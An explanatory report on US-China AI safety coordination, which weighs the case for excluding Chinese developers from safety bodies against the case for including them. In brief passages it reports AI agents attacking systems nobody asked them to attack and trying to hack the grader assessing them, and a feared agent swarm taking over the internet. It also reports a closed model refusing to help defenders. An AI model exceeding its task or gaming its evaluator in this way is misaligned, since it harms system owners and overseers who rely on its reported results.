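# The costs of excluding Chinese developers from AI safety coordination

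## Who coordinates on AI safety and where Chinese developers stand

AI safety coordination consists of arrangements through which developers or governments share safety information, agree on standards or accept common limits on AI. Companies and governments have set up most of these arrangements since 2023, and the participating companies are mainly from the United States and allied countries. Chinese companies mostly do not take part, although they train some of the world's leading models and let anyone download many of them. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much the absence of Chinese developers reduces safety, what it protects, and whether it should continue.

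### The developers and their models

Five Chinese companies come up most often in the debate. DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, trains the Qwen models, and Moonshot, a start-up backed by Alibaba, trains Kimi. The other two are Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax. Some of these firms were close to the leading American companies early on. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of benchmarks, though OpenAI had by then announced o3, a much stronger successor.

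A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the company can watch for misuse, shut down an account or fix a flaw for every user at once. It can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story from September, most leading American models are closed, while China is seeking wide adoption of its cheaper open models abroad, and some have gained ground with American companies. The safeguards that Chinese developers include or omit can therefore affect people who have no other dealings with China.

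Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it to a competitor without permission has become a dispute between governments. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. Beijing has replied, as ABC News reported, that Washington wants to hold back Chinese firms and build a monopoly.

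A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. For instance, a company might test whether a new model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and commit to tighter security or a delayed release if it can. These frameworks are voluntary in most places. They matter for membership in safety bodies because a developer without one has little to show a body that asks for evidence.

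### The coordinating bodies

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which AI companies coordinate with each other on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as a non-profit in 2023, and membership fees fund it. The Forum's *Our mission* lists its work as identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research on safety and security, and helping companies, governments and academics exchange information. The Forum focuses on large risks to the public, mainly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operating board of members' representatives oversees the director, so a Chinese applicant would presumably need the consent of its American competitors.

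In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All are American, but the criteria on the Forum's *Membership* page contain no rule on nationality. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, which in practice means a safety framework. It must also have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, support outside evaluations and independent research, and commit to participate in and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

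To pass the Frontier Model Forum's capability test for membership, a developer needs a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still pass. On Singer's account, DeepSeek would probably have passed in January 2025, because its model competed with o1, which OpenAI had first released in September 2024.

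Much of what Forum members tell each other stays confidential. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information on flaws that let users bypass a model's safeguards, threats to their systems, and worrying capabilities found in testing. They have also used the Forum to share information on distillation, so part of its work is now to defend members against companies that might otherwise be candidates to join.

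Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, want stricter arrangements. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described their plan for an industry standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave its intended name and its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms write and enforce their own rules. The AI companies had at first asked for federal oversight. If the new body follows that model, its members will accept rules and some form of enforcement, whereas the Forum mainly offers advice and a place to exchange information. Developers outside the new body would then be left out of shared rules as well as discussions.

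Governments coordinate through their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain had founded the first such institute, a public body that tests advanced models, in 2023, and several other countries followed. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint tests, which makes the network the closest thing to a shared laboratory for AI safety. China was not a founding member, although the network extends beyond Western countries to Kenya and Singapore. Because the members are governments, a company such as DeepSeek could take part only through a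 Chinese public body.

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and leaders of US companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. All of them except Nvidia and SpaceX were also on the Forum's 2025 list, which included Amazon and Microsoft as well. No Chinese developer appears in either group.

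### How exclusion happens

No single decision keeps Chinese developers out. Four different mechanisms do, and they call for different remedies.

A Chinese firm that has published no safety framework, or cannot show that its reviews could delay a release, fails the Forum's membership criteria, just as an American firm would. The firm could remove this obstacle itself by publishing and following a framework.

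*US export-control and entity lists.* The US Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence. The department added Zhipu in January 2025. A listed company can still read an open standard or attend an open conference, because listing does not forbid conversation and information that is already public generally falls outside the rules. But a cautious lawyer would advise against a confidential exchange of technical detail about a model's weaknesses, because some of that detail might count as controlled technology. Only the US government can lift this barrier. The better-known controls on advanced chips limit the hardware Chinese firms can build with, but do not restrict whom an American company may talk to.

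Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China, as ABC News reported, and both have said that the United States has a national security imperative to protect its lead. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. These restrictions apply to customers, not safety talks, but they hinder the talks because a Chinese laboratory that hears of a flaw in an American model cannot open an account to reproduce it.

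Chinese developers can be excluded without any rule against them, simply because organisers don't invite them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their standards authority among themselves, and the White House made its accord with American companies. An organiser can reverse such a choice more easily than a government can rewrite export law, but must then publicly defend inviting a Chinese firm.

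Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Observers concluded from this that Beijing also limits its firms' foreign ties.

Of the four, non-invitation probably explains the most. The Forum's published criteria would admit a Chinese company that met them, and the Entity List covers only some developers. American developers can evidently share a technical standards body with a Chinese company. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block helped to found in December 2025, develops open standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its concerns include security and governance. In October 2026 it announced that Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology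 company, had joined as a Gold Member, in a quarter that brought its membership to 305 organisations. The Foundation's work is open and its members exchange no secrets, so its example doesn't settle whether American and Chinese developers could share a body used mainly for confidential exchange.

### Where Chinese developers have taken part

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of some British politicians. Alibaba and Tencent attended, and the Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced models could cause serious harm and called for cooperation on the risks. But China was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed with leading companies the next day on testing new models before release.

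The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, turned to the companies. The British and South Korean governments drew up the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which a developer promises to define thresholds of intolerable risk and to say what it will do if a model crosses them. Sixteen companies signed at the outset:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
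- from Canada, Cohere, and from France, Mistral AI;
- from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics;
- from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute;
- from China, Zhipu.

The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. According to Singer, the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought the commitments would be worth much less without them, and the low Chinese turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar commitments in China.

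Safety commitments and export controls can treat the same company in conflicting ways, and nobody is responsible for reconciling them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit itself, so it had moved closer than any other Chinese developer to what Western developers had committed to. Eight months later, the US government put it on the Entity List, saying it had helped to modernise the Chinese military.

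The most prominent invitation to Chinese developers came from the United Nations. On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council that month, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) called it the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The day before the meeting, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek would brief the members alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that Moonshot was also invited and quoted Chinese experts who saw the invitation as recognition that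 AI governance needs Chinese firms.

Neither company seems to have spoken. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that the briefings were given by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Xinhua's report for domestic readers, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), named the same four as the invited speakers. In Pakistan, The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) also mentioned only those three companies. Xinhua had good reason to report a speech by DeepSeek, so the absence of one from its reports is fairly strong evidence that there was none. None of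 these accounts explains what happened to the invitation. Citing the meeting as an occasion when Chinese and American developers briefed the Council together would be a mistake, although some of the advance coverage suggests it was one.

The proposals the Council heard would be hard to carry out without China. According to Xinhua, Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and a system for notifying others of serious incidents. Bengio called for a shared definition of an AI incident. The two governments that matter most then took opposing positions. The Center on International Cooperation quoted Michael Kratsios,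 the White House science adviser, as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke against "digital hegemony" and, as The News International reported, called AI a shared asset for all humanity. Even so, Washington and Beijing reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents that same week.

### Three positions

American developers do not clearly favor either excluding Chinese developers or cooperating with them. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development on safety grounds and for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. He also wrote, as quoted by ABC News, that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation. Much of the disagreement is about which kinds of contact are safe, and the participants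 hold roughly three views on that question.

Opponents of admitting Chinese developers argue that membership would shrink the American lead and give secrets to firms that the Chinese state can direct, in return for promises that outsiders cannot check.

Advocates of including Chinese developers argue that standards, warnings and limits do too little if they leave out the companies whose models much of the world downloads. They also argue that no Western developer will hold back for long while Chinese competitors keep advancing.

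Advocates of limited cooperation argue that an engineered pathogen or an out-of-control AI system would harm both sides, and that both sides can work together on such dangers while withholding anything that would help a rival build stronger models.

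## The case for keeping Chinese developers out

The case against admitting Chinese developers to safety bodies rests on four premises:

1. Companies share sensitive findings only with members they trust.
2. Chinese companies cannot refuse their own government, so the Chinese state can obtain whatever they learn.
3. A Western lead over China buys time for safety work and strength for later bargaining.
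4. A small group of like-minded members agrees faster, and on stricter rules.

If all four hold, a Western-only coalition (a safety body whose members all come from the United States and allied countries) does more for safety than a wider one would. People who hold these views mostly write about stolen technology, chips or supply chains, so the argument about membership partly extends what they say.

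### Trust between members

A warning about a weakness in an AI model can also help someone attack that model. If a company tells others that a certain kind of prompt gets round its safeguards, they can check their own models for the same flaw, but any of them could also use the prompt. Companies therefore share less when they distrust a recipient, and one distrusted member of a group can reduce what all the others disclose.

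On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum. This includes distillation, which Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of that February. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security institute, welcomed the plan in FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Burnham does not discuss whether a Chinese company could join the Forum, but it is hard to see how one could take part in this work, because it would learn which patterns of use reveal copying.

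Even American companies are cautious about sharing information with each other, partly for legal reasons. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. Reports on distillation can contain such information, along with large amounts of user data. Burnham wants the two agencies to issue new guidance and Congress to amend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. He also wants faster work on an information-sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security, which the Trump administration proposed in July 2025 and which still had no timeline in February 2026. American companies would be unlikely to pass user data to Homeland Security through a body with Chinese members, so the argument from trust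 grows stronger as safety bodies work more closely with the US government.

Researchers could test whether a Chinese member would make the others disclose less by comparing how many reports members file, and how detailed they are, in bodies with and without Chinese companies. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so outsiders would find this comparison difficult.

### Control by the Chinese state

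Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes Chinese AI laboratories as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers in those laboratories worry about AI risks. But the researchers' good intentions offer little protection if the party can demand whatever they have.

Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built the model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access and could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to safety warnings, because any government that obtains a company's report of a flaw can exploit that flaw until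 someone repairs it.

In April 2025 the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security.

This premise contains a legal claim and a practical one. Anyone can read the statutes to check whether Chinese law obliges a company to hand over information. It is much harder to establish how often officials would ask an AI company what it had learned in a foreign safety body, since neither side would be likely to publish the request. Supporters of exclusion can answer that the legal power is enough, because a cautious member will assume Beijing will use it.

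### Whether Beijing's safety diplomacy is tactical

If the Chinese state can direct its companies, its reasons for wanting them in safety bodies matter too. The suspicious view is that it wants to gain time for Chinese laboratories to catch up, since they are short of advanced chips, largely because of American export controls. Chinese officials can discuss risks for years without promising anything that outsiders could check. They can also use the talks to argue against the controls, while American officials have a reason to put off new ones for fear of disrupting the talks. On this view, membership in a safety body would also make Chinese companies look like responsible partners, which would make sanctions against them harder to defend.

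Anthropic makes part of this argument. It notes that executives at leading Chinese laboratories openly complain that a lack of chips is holding them back. It says the people in China who call the chip controls futile are mainly party officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Anthropic is writing about chips, and extending its argument to safety talks requires evidence that Beijing connects the two. Some evidence comes from Geneva in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI and the Chinese side protested against American restrictions.

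That falls well short of showing that China's interest in safety is a pretence. A government can both fear AI accidents and want chips, and Anthropic itself supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts. A better test is whether Beijing accepts commitments that bring it no relief from export controls. Its narrow agreement with Washington on AI incidents in September would be evidence of sincerity if the Americans made no concessions on chips to get it.

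### What a lead would buy

The best-known recent argument for protecting the American lead comes from Amodei (2026), who also wants to slow AI down. He gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader assessing them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

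Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Communist Party. If Chinese laboratories were nine months behind, for example, American companies could spend up to nine months on additional safety work before falling behind. A longer lead would give them more time, so Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against chip smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China.

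Yet Amodei does not support total exclusion. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its safety practices. Anthropic has already committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would deny China chips and leave its companies out of the agreement among democracies, but he also wants China to accept limits of its own, because slowing AI worldwide requires its cooperation.

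Beijing objected to this combination. The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) saw an attempt to lock in America's commercial and technological advantage in the name of safety. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, criticized Amodei for asking China to cooperate while seeking restrictions to slow it down.

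In its May paper, Anthropic says the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington tightened chip controls and stopped distillation. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also expects a close race to weaken safety on both sides, because companies would rush out models with fewer checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. With a large lead, it argues, democracies could negotiate with authoritarian states on "favorable terms" and would have more influence over safety in China.

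The US government also puts the lead first, but draws a different conclusion. President Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins", and has resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States, ABC News reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Amodei wants to use the lead to make time for safety work, whereas Trump and Bessent treat it as something to keep. If American companies never slow down, the lead gives them no extra time for safety. Global Times made a similar point in September, citing a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. The newspaper is state-run and has its own reasons for doubting Amodei, but readers can check the point by watching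 whether American companies that are ahead delay their models.

The length of the American lead is another factual question, although people disagree about how to measure it. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, points out that one country might have the best model while the other has more factory robots, and that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. People who accept the usual measure still disagree about whether the lead is long enough for the United States to slow AI progress alone. *America First*, an online essay, raises the possibility that it could, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied to a later essay in which Amodei again rejected a pause and insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland thinks the United States will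 probably need an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

The claim about bargaining is the hardest to test in advance. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get Beijing to agree to a deal that binds both sides. Bauschard raises a more serious danger, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could.

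A judgement about who should be in charge underlies these forecasts. Anthropic believes that elected governments should shape the rules for AI, and measuring the lead cannot show whether that is right. Preferring an American lead also does not settle who should belong to a safety body, because the United States can withhold chips from China regardless of who attends the meetings. Admitting Chinese developers would shrink the lead only if they learned something there that helped them build stronger models, or if their membership made export controls harder to maintain.

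### Small groups and strict rules

Amodei's second step depends on the idea that companies in democratic countries can agree on more, and sooner, than a group that includes companies everywhere. Strict rules need inspection, such as by the embedded evaluators he proposes, and American companies would find it easier to admit the same inspectors than to arrange equivalent access in Beijing or Hangzhou. Current safety practices also differ. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A body that needed the consent of all these laboratories might have to set weaker rules for every member.

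Governments have acted on similar reasoning to protect technology. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping that aims to secure AI supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's aim as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

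The signatories reason that economic security is part of national security and that no country can protect these supply chains alone, as the State Department explained in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). One partner with weak controls could let a rival obtain what the others are guarding. The declaration therefore sets out a common way to identify critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks, and sensitive technologies. These technologies include goods, software and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who convened the signing, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must win the AI race in innovation, market share and supply chains, and that its opponents use other countries' dependence on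 them for political coercion.

The declaration does not determine who may join an AI safety body. But one of its five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience, and governments that read "knowledge" broadly could take it to include the technical details of a safety test.

Pax Silica is mixed evidence that small groups agree on strict rules. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the full grouping, and notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. Only ten governments signed the more specific text in November, which fits the idea that smaller groups can go further. Still, the declaration relies on each country to enforce its own policies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not democracies, so the signatories are united more by a shared interest than by a shared political system. China's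 foreign ministry responded that nobody should form exclusive blocs in AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*.

Researchers could test the premise more directly by comparing how long different groups took to agree and what they committed to. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are hard for supporters of exclusion to explain, because Zhipu accepted the same text as the leading American companies. But the commitments were voluntary and let each developer set its own thresholds, so they show only that a mixed group can agree on fairly loose rules.

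## The case for including Chinese developers

Supporters of inclusion argue that loose rules covering every leading developer may reduce risk more than strict rules covering only American ones. They argue that a severe AI accident or attack would cross borders, and that Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to cause one. Supporters also think that companies follow rules more willingly when they had a say in them, and that regular contact builds the trust both sides would need in a crisis. They warn that exclusion pushes China to found its own institutions.

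### Dangers that cross borders

Senior Chinese and Western scientists have made this argument together through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* profiles scientists including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

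The Venice meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. The signatories wanted states to prepare for AI emergencies and encourage research on verifying safety claims. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. One of those red lines rules out AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously.

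Some Americans who work on security policy agree. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to China in spring 2026, where they argued that loss of control over AI threatens both countries.

In the Hugging Face incident, defenders responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, after a closed American model refused to help. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, discusses this in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. She takes it as evidence that one country's gain in AI need not be the other's loss. It is weaker evidence for including Chinese developers in safety coordination, because the defenders needed no agreement with Zhipu to use its model.

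### How close Chinese developers are

Opponents of inclusion rarely deny that AI accidents could cross borders; they are more likely to argue that American companies will meet the worst dangers first. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind American ones. He attributed the lag partly to export controls on chips and partly to a shortage of capital. In July, Hajdari (2026) wrote in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* that China had spent the year closing the gap.

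People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites a much smaller difference, a 2.7% American lead in the Arena ratings as of March, taken from Stanford University's AI Index. Those ratings come from people who compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

Even on Chan's estimate, the gap only delays when Chinese laboratories reach hazardous abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If Chinese laboratories trail by six to nine months, one of them would have a comparable model between October 2026 and January 2027. Supporters of inclusion can therefore accept the same estimate of the lead as Amodei, who wants to use those months for safety work, and still worry about what happens once they end.

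Chinese developers may also do less safety testing. Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, heard in Shanghai that chip shortages leave laboratories with fewer resources for it. The people who told him this want the chip controls lifted, so their account is partly an argument for lifting them. He also found that the number of Chinese models on show had fallen sharply from more than 100 a year earlier. If the industry keeps consolidating, a safety body could cover most of the risk by admitting a handful of companies.

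### Rules that Chinese companies did not write

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were an early example of AI safety coordination without most Chinese companies. In a January 2025 commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, called their absence a "substantial limitation" of industry-led efforts. A promise to hold back a dangerous model does less good if a competitor who never made the promise releases a similar one.

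Supporters also credit earlier invitations with changing the debate inside China. Chinese scientists attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, and some prominent ones signed a public statement that year on the risk of human extinction from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that including them helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though a lower one than economic growth.

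Chinese institutions then adopted several foreign practices. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) observes that the pledges Chinese companies signed in December 2024 closely follow the Seoul text. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. They also published test results for Chinese and foreign models, and the laboratory ran evaluations with software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

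This record supports contact with Chinese developers more clearly than it supports giving them membership. The companies' pledges followed a public text and the Shanghai laboratory used free software, neither of which required joining a Western body. Membership would give companies a say in drafting the rules, but nobody has yet shown how much that would change their behaviour.

OpenAI has come closer than other American developers to proposing an AI governance body that includes China. In May 2026 its executive Chris Lehane suggested an American-led organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and includes China as a member. It could grow out of links between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and safety institutes elsewhere. The White House would probably not welcome it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global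 AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In Shanghai two months later, several people told Graylin, without his asking, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation on the same model.

### Contact before a crisis

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Politico first reported the visit on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised the story for SFist, a local news site. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

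Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible internationally coordinated slowdown. Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

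American developers discuss both subjects constantly, yet their researchers had to ask a visiting non-profit. That non-profit, Concordia, is not a frontier developer and cannot make promises for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Major Chinese developers were also missing from earlier meetings in Geneva, where OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and Chinese state-backed institutions in July and October 2023. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to a Financial Times report that DailyAI relayed.

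*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested reason for contact. Former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But Beijing can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, which is what opponents fear.

Trust is scarce on the Chinese side too. The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. One proposal he heard is meant to work without trust, following the precedent of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted common signals and rules to avoid collisions. Under an AI version, both countries would use the same names for types of incident, the same reporting format and the same thresholds for treating an incident as urgent. The two navies expected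 to remain adversaries when they began using their rules, so the precedent suggests that countries can adopt regular procedures before they trust each other, even if that trust never develops.

### China's own organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the main evidence that China will build its own institutions. Premier Li Qiang announced Beijing's support for the idea in July 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that in June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited every country to join, while the G7 was discussing access to leading American models for "trusted partners".

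Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and governance. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

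By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). On 9 November the foreign ministry said it was still working to make WAICO operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, Xinhua reported.

Graylin writes that some people think China wants to use WAICO to set standards and make other countries dependent before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. Others point out that WAICO's programme of training and access to computing closely matches a fund that the UN secretary-general has proposed. Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intent and the second is right about what WAICO will do. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers and help with WAICO's technical standards.

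It is less clear that exclusion from safety bodies caused any of this. WAICO's programme is mostly about access to AI, and Beijing would have reason to offer that to developing countries even if the Frontier Model Forum admitted Zhipu. Graylin's ranking of what Chinese contacts wanted from Washington put removal from sanctions and export-control lists first and did not include seats in Western safety bodies. Of the five arguments for inclusion, this one has the weakest support.

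### Where officials and scientists differ

In his speech opening the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping (2026) called for AI to remain under human control. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", an evident reference to American restrictions, and to recognise the importance of the United Nations. In September, when a reporter asked about American calls for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that no country or enterprise could solve the problem alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). When the ministry objected to exclusive blocs after the San Francisco Declaration, it also objected to drawing ideological lines in AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

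Chinese officials are mainly defending the right of states to take part and to obtain technology, while the IDAIS scientists are concerned with preventing catastrophe and want enforcement. Their Venice statement suggests letting companies into markets only if they comply with global standards, which would shut out any Chinese developer that didn't comply. The Chinese government might find that hard to accept, since it condemns exclusive groups.

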